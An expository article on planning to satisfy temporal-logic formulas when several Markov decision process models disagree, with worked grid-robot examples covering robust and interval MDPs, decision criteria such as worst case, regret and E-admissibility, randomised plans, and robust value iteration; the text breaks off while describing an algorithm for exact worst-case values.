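# Planning for temporal-logic satisfaction when several dynamics models disagree

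## What is being planned, and how do dynamics models come to disagree?

Planning under uncertainty means choosing actions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. Researchers in formal verification and control often write the goal as a logical formula, such as "always avoid the hazard and eventually deliver the parcel", and then compute the plan most likely to satisfy it. The standard algorithms take one exact model of how the world responds to actions, but planners often have several. Two engineers may have written down different numbers, a data set may be too small to determine the right ones, or neural networks trained on the same recordings may make different predictions. The same plan can have a different chance of success in each model.

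### The model, the plan and the formula

The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and, for each state and each action available there, a probability distribution over next states. The next states with non-zero probability form the *support* of that distribution. For logical goals each state also carries labels, which are just the words that are true there ("hazard", "goal"). Kwiatkowska and Parker, in *Automated Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, use a robot on a grid of six cells, which is small enough to solve by hand:

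| State | Label | Action | Next state, with probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 (start) | | east | s1 0.6, s0 0.4 |
| s0 (start) | | south | s3 0.8, s4 0.1, s1 0.1 |
| s1 | hazard | east | s2 1 |
| s1 | hazard | south | s4 0.5, s2 0.5 |
| s2 | | stuck | s2 1 |
| s3 | | stuck | s3 1 |
| s4 | | east | s5 1 |
| s4 | | west | s3 0.6, s4 0.4 |
| s5 | goal | west | s4 1 |
| s5 | goal | north | s2 0.9, s5 0.1 |

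Cells s2 and s3 are dead ends. (The original also marks them as a second goal, which plays no part here.)

A policy, or plan, is a rule that picks the next action, possibly at random, based on the history so far. A policy π and a model M together determine a probability distribution over runs. The satisfaction probability $\Pr_M^{\pi}(\varphi)$ is the probability under this distribution that a run satisfies the formula φ. It depends on both π and M, but the planner controls only π.

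The formulas come from linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds four operators to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not": X (next), U (until), G (always) and F (eventually). Three examples cover a good deal of what people ask of a robot:

- G ¬hazard, a safety formula: no state on the run ever carries the label "hazard".
- ¬hazard U goal, reaching while avoiding: the robot gets to the goal after finitely many steps and touches no hazard before that.
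- G F goal, repeated service: at every point of the run a visit to the goal still lies ahead, so the robot visits it infinitely often.

*Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) lists the same requirements: avoid unsafe configurations, complete a task, and keep providing a service. It notes that most earlier work on uncertain MDPs uses total or average reward, which does not express these requirements.

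A formula of this kind keeps its meaning when the transition model changes. *Synthesis of Discounted-Reward Optimal Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo, 2020) defines a formula as true or false of a *word*, the sequence of label sets that the run passes through, and the definition does not use transition probabilities. A new model therefore changes how likely each word is, but not which words satisfy the formula.

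Rewards are less stable. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example in which they fail. An agent can take action a1, which passes through a bad state for one step and then reaches the goal, or action a2, which avoids bad states on the way to the goal but with probability p slips into a bad state that has no exit. For the formula ¬bad U goal, a1 succeeds with probability 0 and a2 with probability 1 − p, so a2 is better for every p below 1. Suppose we instead use rewards of +1 for the goal and −r for each step in a bad state, with a discount factor of 0.8 per step. Up to a common factor, a1 is worth 0.8 − r and a2 is worth 0.8(1 − p) − 5pr, because an endless stream of −r adds up to −5r. At p = 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 makes a2 better. At p = 0.3, a2 is better only if r < −0.48, which is a bonus for hitting bad states.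 If two candidate models put the slip probability at 0.1 and 0.3, the formula therefore favors a2 under both, but no single penalty can do the same. The problem arises because the reward depends only on the current state. One bit of memory that records whether the agent has hit a bad state fixes it, and the automaton in the next step adds such memory systematically.

### Solving one model

On the grid, the formula (G ¬hazard) ∧ (G F goal) means never touching the hazard and visiting the goal infinitely often. The standard method has four steps.

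The planner translates the formula into a deterministic automaton, which reads the run's labels one state at a time and tracks progress. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Controller Synthesis* (Parker, 2015) draws one for this formula with three states, "waiting", "served" and "failed". A goal label moves the automaton to "served", a hazard label moves it permanently to "failed", and a state with neither label moves it back to "waiting". The run satisfies the formula exactly when the automaton is in "served" infinitely often. Deterministic automata with this kind of condition, called a Büchi condition, cannot express every LTL formula, but those with a parity condition can. A parity condition gives each state a number, and the run succeeds if the highest number that recurs forever is even. Here "served" gets 2 and the other two states get 1. Determinism matters because a nondeterministic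 automaton may have to guess what comes later, and *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) notes that a policy cannot make such guesses optimally without access to the future.

Each state of the product pairs one grid cell with one automaton state. The automaton adds no randomness, so the product's probabilities are those of the grid. The robot can reach ten of the 18 possible pairs.

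*This step finds the end components that satisfy the condition.* An end component is a set of states and actions in which a policy can remain forever while visiting every state in it. Hahn and colleagues restate the theorem that, under every policy, a run settles in some end component with probability 1. It is therefore enough to know which end components satisfy the condition; these are called accepting. The dead ends in this product form end components, and none of them is accepting. The robot can also move east and west between s4 and s5 forever. If it has never touched the hazard, the automaton alternates between "waiting" and "served", and the component is accepting. If it has touched the hazard, the automaton stays in "failed", and the component is not accepting.

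*Maximise the probability of reaching an accepting end component.* The pair (s4, waiting) now has value 1, while the dead ends and everything after a hazard have value 0. For the value v of the start this leaves one equation, with "east" on the left and "south" on the right:

$$v = \max\{\,0.6\cdot 0 + 0.4\,v,\;\; 0.8\cdot 0 + 0.1\cdot 1 + 0.1\cdot 0\,\}$$

The solution is v = 0.1, as Kwiatkowska and Parker report. The best plan is to go south, which reaches s4 with probability 0.1, and then shuttle. For the weaker formula F goal, which permits the hazard, the maximum is 0.5, achieved by going east to s1, south to s4 and east again.

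Larger models need linear programming or an iterative method for the last step. The best policy may need memory, but never more than one mode for each automaton state, and it need not randomise. The formula contributes most to the complexity, because the automaton can have a number of states doubly exponential in the formula's length, a bound that *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes* (2020) cites as well known. The complexity is only polynomial in the size of the MDP, according to Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021) in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) lists PRISM, Storm and EPMC among the tools that automate the procedure or a variant of it.

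All candidate models can share one automaton, because it depends only on the formula. The end components depend on the support, and only the last step uses the exact probabilities. A small change in probability can therefore have a large effect if it changes the support. Suppose "east" at s4 slips into the dead end s3 one time in a hundred. A short test could easily miss this, and the maximum probability of satisfying F goal falls only from 0.5 to 0.495. But each round trip between s4 and s5 now carries a 1% risk of getting stuck for good, so the accepting end component is gone and the maximum for the repeated-service formula drops from 0.1 to 0. This is why algorithms for uncertain probabilities often assume that all candidates share one support. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) calls this assumption graph preservation.

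### Randomness and disagreement

PRISM's tutorial *Robot navigation* has the same grid, except that "south" from the start leads to s4 with probability 0.4 rather than 0.1, and to s3 with probability 0.5 rather than 0.8. The same four steps give a maximum probability of 0.4 for the repeated-service formula. The tutorial's version works well as a rival model of the same robot, though nothing suggests it was meant as one.

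Under either model the outcome of "south" is random, so the planner cannot be sure where the robot will land next, however much data it has. A few hundred trial moves would very probably show which model describes the robot. The literature calls the randomness *aleatoric* uncertainty and the doubt about the model *epistemic* uncertainty. For MDPs, these are also called "internal" and "parametric" uncertainty, respectively, as *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) notes.

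The distinction between chance within a model and doubt about which model is correct is easy to overlook when considering a single run. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) gives the example of a coin that may not be fair: on one toss, the chance in the toss and the doubt about the coin combine into uncertainty about one event. Likewise, a planner who thinks the two grids equally likely can put the chance of success on one run at 0.25. Over a thousand runs, however, the robot will succeed about 100 times or about 400 times, depending on which grid is correct, and almost certainly not 250 times.

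Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, doubt that putting such weights on models is always legitimate. Their example is a car whose mass, which affects how it accelerates, lies between 950 and 1050 kg. They see no logical justification for treating the mass as random if nobody knows how likely the different values are. The planner should therefore choose how to represent the disagreement based on what it knows about the source.

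### Four sources of disagreement

**Expert models.** When several experts each provide a complete model, the natural representation is a finite list. A multiple-environment MDP (MEMDP) is a finite set of MDPs with the same states and actions, one of which is the true model throughout. Keeping each model whole is the only way to preserve the links between its probabilities. For example, an expert who believes that the floor is slippery will lower the success probabilities in every cell. Badings and colleagues add that the models may differ in support, so one expert can allow a transition that another thinks is impossible. The experts may also never agree on the numbers. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* calls cases with little prospect of such agreement "deep uncertainty", and in these cases the models in the list have no weights.

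**Finite data.** Suppose engineers try "south" from the start 50 times and the robot lands in s4 five times. The estimate is 0.1, but the usual exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.22. On this grid, the best satisfaction probability for the repeated-service formula equals that one transition probability, so it has the same interval. An interval MDP gives each transition probability a lower and an upper bound and allows any distribution within the bounds. A planner who is willing to start from a prior can instead compute a posterior, a probability distribution over models given the data, which also shows how likely each model is. With a uniform prior on the chance of landing in s4, the posterior mean is 6/52, or about 0.115, and values near 0.2 are possible but unlikely. A planner who cannot settle on one prior may use a set of distributions, called a credal set.

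**Coarse abstraction.** A real robot has a position in metres, which the grid simplifies to a cell. Suppose each cell is one metre long and the robot moves one metre with normally distributed error, standard deviation 0.3 m. It lands in the next cell with probability 0.90 if it starts in the middle of its cell and 0.50 if it starts at the edge. No single probability is right for the whole cell, so the natural representation is again an interval, here from 0.50 to 0.90. Unlike an interval estimated from data, this one will not shrink with more trials, since the error distribution was known from the start. Narrowing it requires smaller cells. The true probability can also vary during a run, because the robot may enter the cell at a different point each time.

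For systems with continuous states, engineers often fit neural networks to recorded motion. Networks that start from different random weights, or train on different samples of the recordings, tend to agree where data are plentiful and disagree where they are scarce. An ensemble is a set of such networks trained on the same task, and the differences between their predictions serve as a sign of uncertainty. An ensemble resembles a list of expert models, but its members are not independent because they share data and usually an architecture, so they can all agree on a wrong prediction. Planners who use ensembles often state the planning task in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for real-valued signals.

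### Disagreement about the number and about the plan

For the repeated-service formula, the chance of success differs by a factor of four between the two grids, but "south" is the best first move in both. A planner could make that move without knowing which grid is right, and would only have to be careful about what chance of success it guarantees.

Kwiatkowska and Parker instead vary p, the probability that "south" at the hazard cell s1 leads to s4. For the formula F goal, the plan that starts east succeeds with probability p. The plan that starts south succeeds with probability 0.1 + 0.1p, since it reaches s4 directly one time in ten and passes through s1 one time in ten. The two probabilities are equal at p = 1/9. (In their setting, an opponent picks the probability from an interval whose lower end is p, but the threshold is the same. Their printed formula takes the minimum of the two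 values, where the threshold requires the maximum.) An expert who puts p at 0.5 should start east, which succeeds with probability 0.5, compared with 0.15 for south. An expert who puts p at 0.1 should start south, which succeeds with probability 0.11, compared with 0.10 for east. Neither plan is best in both models, but choosing the wrong one lowers the success probability by 0.35 in the first model and by only 0.01 in the second.

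## What can "best plan" mean when the models disagree?

Someone who has to send a single robot onto the grid needs a rule that turns the two experts' satisfaction probabilities, (0.50, 0.10) for starting east and (0.15, 0.11) for starting south, into a choice. A rule that looks only at the lower number in each pair picks south, by 0.11 to 0.10. A rule that averages each pair picks east, by 0.30 to 0.13. Statistics, operations research and formal methods have produced several more rules, and an invented example with three models and three plans is enough to make them disagree:

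| Plan | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

A could be a short route through a corridor that is usually crowded in model 3, and B a long detour that meets the same obstacles in every model. We assume for now that the planner has no other plans, and write $p_i(\pi)$ for the satisfaction probability $\Pr_{M_i}^{\pi}(\varphi)$ of plan π in model i. Under any of the rules below, the planner could discard a plan if another did at least as well in every model and better in at least one. It can't discard any plan this way here, because each plan beats each of the others in some model.

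### Rules that give each plan one number

The worst-case satisfaction probability is the lowest entry in the plan's row:

$$\min_i\, p_i(\pi)$$

The worst-case rule chooses the plan whose minimum satisfaction probability across the models is highest. That minimum is 0.40 for plan A, 0.70 for B and 0.68 for C, so the rule picks B. For an infinite set of models, the minimum becomes an infimum. Robust MDPs use this criterion, and *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) uses it for finite lists of models. The rule needs no weights on the models, so a planner can apply it even under deep uncertainty.

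A planner who does have weights $w_i$, which are non-negative and sum to 1, can compute the expected satisfaction probability:

$$\sum_i w_i\, p_i(\pi)$$

With weights (0.45, 0.45, 0.10), the weighted average is 0.8725 for A, 0.70 for B and 0.756 for C, so plan A is best by this measure. In operations research, an MDP with a weighted list of models is called a multi-model MDP. *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* (2024) maximises expected reward in such models. It considers only deterministic plans that depend on the current state and time step, because these are easier to compute, analyse and deploy.

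The weights apply to whole models, and averaging the transition probabilities before computing the satisfaction probability generally gives a different answer. Suppose a move always works in one model and never works in the other, and each model has weight 0.5. A task that needs the move to work twice has an expected satisfaction probability of 0.5. In the averaged model, the move works half the time, independently at each attempt, so the task succeeds with probability 0.25.

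Regret compares a plan with the best that anyone could have done in the same model. If $p_i^*$ is the highest satisfaction probability that any plan achieves in model i, the maximum regret is

$$\max_i\, \big(p_i^* - p_i(\pi)\big)$$

*Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula with discounted reward in place of satisfaction probability. In this example, the best values under the three models are 0.90, 0.95 and 0.90. Plan A has regrets of 0, 0 and 0.50; plan B has 0.20, 0.25 and 0.20; and plan C has 0.22, 0.15 and 0. The rule picks plan C because its maximum regret, 0.22, is the smallest.

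Suppose we add a fourth model in which every plan fails. Every plan's worst case is then 0, so the worst-case rule ranks them all equally, but their maximum regrets don't change. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) concentrates on regret for a similar reason.

The percentile criterion also uses weights, but asks what the plan achieves in most of the models by weight. For a tolerated risk δ it gives the plan the score

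$$\max\Big\{\,y \;:\; \sum_{i\,:\,p_i(\pi)\ge y} w_i \;\ge\; 1-\delta\,\Big\}$$

With the same weights (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) and a tolerated risk of 10%, A scores 0.90 because it reaches at least 0.90 in models 1 and 2, which together have weight 0.90. B scores 0.70 and C scores 0.68. At a tolerated risk of 5%, A's score must also account for model 3, so it falls to 0.40 and B wins. The choice of plan can therefore depend on the tolerated risk δ, which people often set by convention.

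A planner with data but no weights can get a guarantee that looks similar. *Robust Markov Decision Processes: An Introduction Using Convex Optimization and Game Theory* (Grand-Clément, 2026) sets the argument as an exercise. The planner builds an uncertainty set from the data by a method that captures the true model with probability at least 95%, then chooses the plan with the best worst case over that set. Whenever the set contains the true model, the plan does at least as well in reality as its computed worst case, so that worst case is a valid lower bound with probability at least 95%. This probability is over the data sets the planner might have drawn, whereas the probability in the percentile criterion is over the models and has no meaning without a distribution over them.

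### When the weights are only partly known

The expected satisfaction probability favored A because model 3 had a weight of only 0.10. Suppose the planner cannot defend that number and is willing to say only that the weight w of model 3 lies between 0.1 and 0.5, with the rest split equally between models 1 and 2. These weightings form a credal set $\mathcal{K}$, and the expected satisfaction probabilities become functions of w:

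$$A:\ 0.925-0.525\,w \qquad B:\ 0.70 \qquad C:\ 0.74+0.16\,w$$

A plan now has a lower and an upper expected satisfaction probability:

$$\min_{w\in\mathcal{K}} \sum_i w_i\,p_i(\pi) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{w\in\mathcal{K}} \sum_i w_i\,p_i(\pi)$$

The lower and upper values are 0.6625 and 0.8725 for A, 0.70 and 0.70 for B, and 0.756 and 0.82 for C. Maximising the lower value (Γ-maximin) selects C, while maximising the upper value (Γ-maximax) selects A. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares these rules with several others, assuming that the decision does not influence the unknown quantity. In planning, this means that the choice of plan must not affect which model is true.

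Two of the earlier criteria are special cases of the lower expectation. If the credal set has only one weighting, the lower and upper values both equal the ordinary expected satisfaction probability. If it contains every possible weighting, the lower value is the worst case, because an average is never below its smallest term and equals that term when all the weight is on the worst model. A credal set between these extremes lets the planner use partial knowledge, such as "model 3 is no more likely than the other two together".

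Another approach is to ask which plans have any weighting in their favor. A plan is *E-admissible* if it maximises the expected satisfaction probability for at least one weighting in the credal set:

$$\exists\, w\in\mathcal{K}\;\;\forall \pi' :\quad \sum_i w_i\,p_i(\pi)\;\ge\;\sum_i w_i\,p_i(\pi')$$

*Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* (2022) credits the criterion to the philosopher Isaac Levi. In the example, plan A is optimal up to w = 0.27, where A and C both have an expected value of 0.783, and C is optimal above that. B is not optimal for any w, so the E-admissible plans are A and C.

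E-admissibility does not determine which of the two plans to use. As Troffaes points out, though, a smaller credal set can only shorten the list of E-admissible plans. If new data rule out weights above 0.2 for model 3, only A is left. Γ-maximin usually selects a single plan even before new data arrive, and in this example it would switch from C to A as soon as the upper limit on w fell below 0.32, while C was still E-admissible.

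A more lenient criterion, *maximality*, rejects a plan only if a single rival has a higher expected value under every weighting in the credal set (*Nonlinear desirability theory*, 2022). C does better than B for every w between 0.1 and 0.5, so maximality also rejects B. If the planner knew nothing about the weights and allowed all of them, maximality would keep B, because A is worse than B in model 3 and C is worse than B in model 1. E-admissibility would still reject B.

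### Tossing a coin between plans

A policy may pick actions at random, so the planner can also mix plans. Suppose it runs A with probability q and C otherwise, and tosses the coin once, before the run. The satisfaction probabilities in the three models are then

$$0.68+0.22\,q, \qquad 0.80+0.15\,q, \qquad 0.90-0.50\,q$$

The probability of satisfying the formula is never lowest in model 2. Raising q increases this probability in model 1 and decreases it in model 3, so the worst-case probability is highest when the two are equal, at q = 0.22/0.72 ≈ 0.306. With this q, the mixture satisfies the formula with probability 0.747 in model 1, 0.846 in model 2 and 0.747 in model 3, which is better than B in all three.

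Grand-Clément constructs a policy that produces the same behavior by picking one action at a time. After each history, the policy computes the probability that A would have chosen the actions taken so far and multiplies it by 0.306, then computes the same probability for C and multiplies it by 0.694. It follows A's or C's rule for the next action with probabilities proportional to these two products. The calculation does not use the transition probabilities, so one policy reproduces the mixture in every model. The proof is written for discounted reward, but it works by matching the distribution over histories, so it also applies to temporal-logic formulas.

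No other mixture of the three plans guarantees more than 0.747. To see this, put weight 0.694 on model 1, none on model 2 and 0.306 on model 3. The expected satisfaction probabilities are

$$A:\ 0.694\cdot 0.90+0.306\cdot 0.40\approx 0.747 \qquad C:\ 0.694\cdot 0.68+0.306\cdot 0.90\approx 0.747$$

and 0.70 for B. Under these weights every mixture of A, B and C has an expected value of at most 0.747, and a worst case can never exceed an expected value.

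The argument also runs in the other direction. The coin toss achieves at least 0.747 in each model, so its expected value is at least 0.747 under any weights whatsoever. Some plan therefore always reaches that level, and no weighting can push the best expected value below it. The weights (0.694, 0, 0.306) do push it down to 0.747, which makes them the *least favourable distribution*. In symbols, with π now ranging over mixtures as well,

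$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_i\, p_i(\pi)\;=\;\min_{w}\,\max_{\pi}\,\sum_i w_i\,p_i(\pi)\;\approx\;0.747$$

Kleine Buening and colleagues, who use the name "worst-case prior", prove this equality for finitely many MDPs with a finite horizon and known rewards. LTL formulas are evaluated over infinite runs, but the equality still holds for finitely many models if we replace each maximum over plans with a supremum. This is because mixing plans makes the set of achievable probability vectors convex, which is enough for the minimax theorem to apply here.

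The least favourable weights are not an estimate of how likely the models are. Model 2 has weight 0 only because it never limits the guarantee. (The number 0.306 appears both as a mixing probability and as a weight because A in model 1 and C in model 3 happen to have the same satisfaction probability, 0.90.)

B is never E-admissible, however large the credal set, because under any weights A or C has an expected value of at least 0.747, while B has 0.70. Among unmixed plans, the worst-case rule therefore picked the only one that is not best under any weighting. Troffaes gives an example with the same pattern, involving six bets on a coin whose chance of heads lies between 28% and 70%. Γ-maximin selects the bet that pays 2.35 on either side, although that bet is not the best for any chance of heads. One of the other bets pays 0 on heads and 4 on tails, and another pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails.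 Taking the first of these one time in five and the second otherwise pays 2.40 on average whichever side comes up.

Mixing plans can't improve an expected value in this way. With fixed weights, a mixture's expected value is the average of its plans' expected values, so it can't exceed the better one. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that, for finite horizons, some deterministic plan is therefore optimal for any distribution over MDPs, though it may have to depend on the history. Mixing can improve the worst case here because A and C have their low values in different models. The mixture guarantees 0.747, whereas averaging the plans' separate worst cases, 0.40 and 0.68, with the mixing probabilities gives only 0.594.

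Randomising also improves the results under the other cautious criteria. The same coin toss lowers the maximum regret from C's 0.22 to 0.153. For the credal set with w between 0.1 and 0.5, running A with probability 0.234 and C otherwise raises the lower expectation from 0.756 to 0.783. Lutz and colleagues search only for deterministic plans without memory, mainly to keep the search finite, but acknowledge that randomised plans may do better on some problems. Even with this restriction, finding the plan with the smallest maximum regret is NP-hard. Randomisation can also help with logical objectives. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (Raskin and Sankur, 2018) gives a small example with two models in which a plan must randomise between two actions to reach the target with probability 0.5 in both.

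The guarantee of 0.747 holds before the coin toss. Afterwards the robot carries out either A, whose worst case is 0.40, or C, whose worst case is 0.68. The guarantee also requires that the true model does not depend on the result of the toss. If it could, the worst case would be model 3 for A and model 1 for C. The mixture would then guarantee only 0.594, and B, which guarantees 0.70, would again be the best choice.

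## How is the worst-case satisfaction probability computed from intervals and other independent uncertainty sets?

With three candidate models, a planner can find a plan's worst case by computing the satisfaction probability under each model and taking the lowest. An interval MDP contains infinitely many models, so the planner cannot try them all. Robust MDPs instead treat the choice of next-state distribution as independent for each state and action, so the planner can compute the worst-case distribution for each state-action pair separately.

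### A game against nature

Suilen and colleagues describe a robust MDP as a game between the planner and nature. In state s, the planner picks an action a. Nature sees the action and picks a distribution p from the uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$, trying to make the plan fail. The next state is then drawn from p.

Choosing the worst-case probabilities separately for each state and action is exact only if the uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning that the choice at one state and action does not restrict the choice at any other. In one of Suilen and colleagues' examples, two actions in the same state each have an unknown probability between 0.1 and 0.9, and the two can vary independently. In another, the second probability must be exactly twice the first, so the set is not rectangular in this sense.

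A planner can ignore a link between uncertain probabilities and still get a valid lower bound, but the bound may be loose. Suppose a drone flies out with success probability p and back with success probability 1 − p, because wind that helps on one leg hinders on the other, and p lies between 0.1 and 0.9. The round trip succeeds with probability at least 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.09. If the planner lets the two probabilities vary independently, the worst case is 0.1 for each leg, and the bound falls to 0.01.

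For a rectangular set, let V(s) be the highest probability of reaching a target that the planner can guarantee from s. After one step, the rest of the run is the same problem from the next state, and nature's pick has not limited what it can do there. It therefore only has to minimise the average value of the next state:

$$V(s)\;=\;\max_{a}\;\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\;\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V(s')\qquad\text{for } s \text{ outside the target}$$

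Robust value iteration keeps V at 1 on the target, starts with V = 0 everywhere else, and repeatedly applies the right-hand side there. After n rounds, V(s) is the probability the planner can guarantee of reaching the target from s within n steps. As n grows, V(s) rises towards the true value.

As an example, take the robot grid with the formula F goal and replace some of its probabilities with intervals:

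| State and action | Next state, with interval |
|---|---|
| s0, east | s1 [0.5, 0.7], s0 [0.3, 0.5] |
| s0, south | s3 [0.7, 0.9], s4 [0.05, 0.2], s1 [0.05, 0.2] |
| s1, south | s4 [0.4, 0.6], s2 [0.4, 0.6] |

The robot is certain to reach the goal from s4, so s4 has value 1. From s1, the worst case is the smallest allowed probability of moving to s4, so s1 has value 0.4. For the start state, the first six rounds give 0, 0.05, 0.225, 0.3125, 0.356 and 0.378, and the limit is 0.4. The robot should go east, because going south guarantees only 0.05 · 1 + 0.05 · 0.4 = 0.07.

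In this example, the gap to 0.4 halves with each round from the third onwards. If nature could hold the robot at s0 with probability 0.999, each round would close only a thousandth of the gap, and a program that stopped when the values barely changed could stop far too early. For ordinary MDPs, one remedy is to compute a second sequence of decreasing upper bounds and stop when the two sequences are close. In a robust MDP, the second sequence can get stuck, as explained below.

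### Sorting the next states

Each round solves nature's minimisation once for every state and action. For intervals, this only requires sorting the next states by value. Nature first assigns every next state its lower bound, then distributes the remaining probability from the lowest-value state upward, filling each to its upper bound before moving to the next. The best case reverses the order.

Suppose the next states have values 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and their probability intervals are [0.5, 0.8], [0.1, 0.4] and [0.05, 0.3]. The lower bounds add up to 0.65, which leaves a probability of 0.35 to assign. In the worst case, 0.25 goes to the state with value 0.1, reaching its upper bound of 0.3, and the remaining 0.10 goes to the state with value 0.5.

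| Value of next state | Interval | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | [0.5, 0.8] | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | [0.1, 0.4] | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | [0.05, 0.3] | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| **Average value** | | **0.58** | **0.80** |

The minimum is 0.58 because nature can lower the average only by moving probability from a higher-value state to a lower-value one, and no such move remains after the procedure. The state with value 0.1 is at its upper bound, and the state with value 0.9 is at its lower bound.

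The probabilities have to add up to 1, and ignoring this gives a bound that is too low. Multiplying each value by the lower bound on its probability and adding the results gives 0.505, which no distribution within the intervals produces. Sorting takes little computation because all states and actions use the same values V in a given round, so a program can sort the states once per round and reuse the order.

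### From reaching a target to LTL

*Robust control of uncertain Markov Decision Processes with temporal logic specifications* (Wolff, Topcu and Murray, 2012) combines this procedure with the automaton method for a single model. It builds the product of the uncertain MDP and the automaton, where each transition keeps its interval from the MDP. It then maximises the worst-case probability of satisfying the formula.

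To satisfy the repeated-service formula (G ¬hazard) ∧ (G F goal), the robot still has to go south and land directly in s4. The lowest probability the uncertainty set allows for this is 0.05, so the planner can guarantee a satisfaction probability of 0.05, compared with 0.1 when the probabilities are known exactly.

Before running the robust iteration, Wolff and colleagues transform the product into a stochastic shortest path problem. The usual convergence theorem for such problems assumes that the run eventually reaches a terminal state, which fails if a policy can circle forever among states that are neither accepting nor lost. A standard remedy is to merge each such group of states into one state, keeping only the actions that can leave the group. The method then finds a policy whose guarantee is within ε of the best, taking O(log(1/ε)) times as long as solving the non-robust problem. In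 their 2011 technical report, Wolff and colleagues abstract a dynamical system into a finite MDP and run the resulting policy on the original system.

The method relies on graph preservation, as Asadi and colleagues note. The planner can therefore compute the end components once, from any model in the set, and nature affects only the probability of reaching them.

### When a lower bound is zero

Suppose a robot waits at a door that opens with probability p at each step, and the goal is on the other side. If p lies in [0.01, 0.9], the robot eventually gets through with probability 1, so the worst-case probability of F goal is 1. The same holds for any positive lower bound on p. If p lies in [0, 0.9], the worst-case probability is 0, because nature can set p = 0, which removes the only exit from the waiting state and turns it into an end component in which the formula fails.

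The equation for V shows the same jump. At the door it reads

$$V=\min_{p\in[0,\,0.9]}\big(p\cdot 1+(1-p)\,V\big)$$

and every V between 0 and 1 solves it. Iteration from below starts at 0 and stays there, which is correct. Iteration from above starts at 1 and also stays there, so the two sequences never meet.

Nature can also add an exit, such as the rare slip from s4 into the dead end s3 that made repeated service impossible on the grid. After 50 trials without a slip, the 95% interval for its probability is roughly [0, 0.07]. The worst-case satisfaction probability from s4 is then 0, but a planner that treats the unseen slip as impossible would compute 1.

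Replacing each zero lower bound with a tiny positive number such as 10⁻⁶ restores graph preservation, but it can change the guarantee. For the slip this does no harm, because the worst case was already 0. For the door it raises the guarantee from 0 to 1, even though nobody measured the 10⁻⁶ and the robot may have to wait a million steps on average. With a deadline of 1,000 steps, the same replacement raises the worst-case probability of getting through only from 0 to about 0.001.

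In *Satisfiability Bounds for ω-regular Properties in Interval-valued Markov Chains*, Dutreix and Coogan (2018) treat the case without actions, where only nature chooses. Nature can turn a transition on or off if its lower bound is zero and its upper bound is positive. Trying every combination is impractical, since a product with ten states can have up to 10¹⁰ of them. They prove that one assignment of the probabilities makes the set of non-accepting states as large as possible, and that this set can be used for every starting state. The worst case is then a reachability problem, in which nature maximises the probability of ending up in that set.

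*Satisfiability Bounds for ω-Regular Properties in Bounded-Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Weininger, Meggendorfer and Křetínský, 2022) adds the planner's actions. A bounded-parameter MDP is another name for an interval MDP. The paper's example has three states, q0, q1 and q2, and a run succeeds if it visits q1 infinitely often and q2 only finitely often. In the worst case, nature sets the probability of returning from q2 to q0 to zero, so half the runs get stuck in q2 and the guaranteed satisfaction probability is 0.5. If the probability of returning were always positive, every run would eventually reach q1 and the guarantee would be 1.

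One way to avoid requiring graph preservation is to treat nature's options as moves in a finite game. The distributions allowed by the intervals form a polytope, and each is a mixture of its corners, so nature needs only one move per corner. In the sorting example, the polytope has six corners, including the worst case (0.50, 0.20, 0.30) and the best case (0.80, 0.15, 0.05). The result is a stochastic game in which the planner chooses the move in some states and nature chooses in the others. Algorithms for such games do not need graph preservation because they account for which exits nature can open or close.

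The best case is easier to compute because nature and the planner both maximize the satisfaction probability, so they can be treated as one player. Weininger and colleagues show that this takes polynomial time. The worst case is harder because each action's uncertainty set can have many corners. With 20 next states and intervals of equal width centered on the estimated probabilities, none touching 0 or 1, a single action has 184,756 corners.

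### Exact values without listing the corners

Asadi and colleagues compute the exact worst-case value for parity objectives, and hence for LTL, without explicitly constructing this game. Their method accepts any uncertainty set that linear inequalities can describe, including sets that allow a probability of zero.

The planner and nature each provably have an optimal policy that is deterministic and memoryless in the product. For each product state and action, nature can always pick the same corner of the uncertainty set. Randomizing raised the guarantee from 0.70 to 0.747 in the three-model example of the previous section, but it gains nothing here because nature sees the chosen action before it picks the probabilities.

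The method improves the planner's policy step by step and computes the worst-case satisfaction probability of each policy. Once the policy is fixed, only nature has choices left, and the model is a *robust Markov chain*. Finding its value takes two calculations.

The algorithm looks for end components in which nature can keep the run forever and make the formula fail. It splits the product into the largest groups of states that nature can keep the run inside. If the highest parity number in a group is odd, nature can make the formula fail by visiting every state in the group infinitely often. If the highest number is even, nature has to avoid the states with that number, so the algorithm deletes them and repeats the search on the remaining states.

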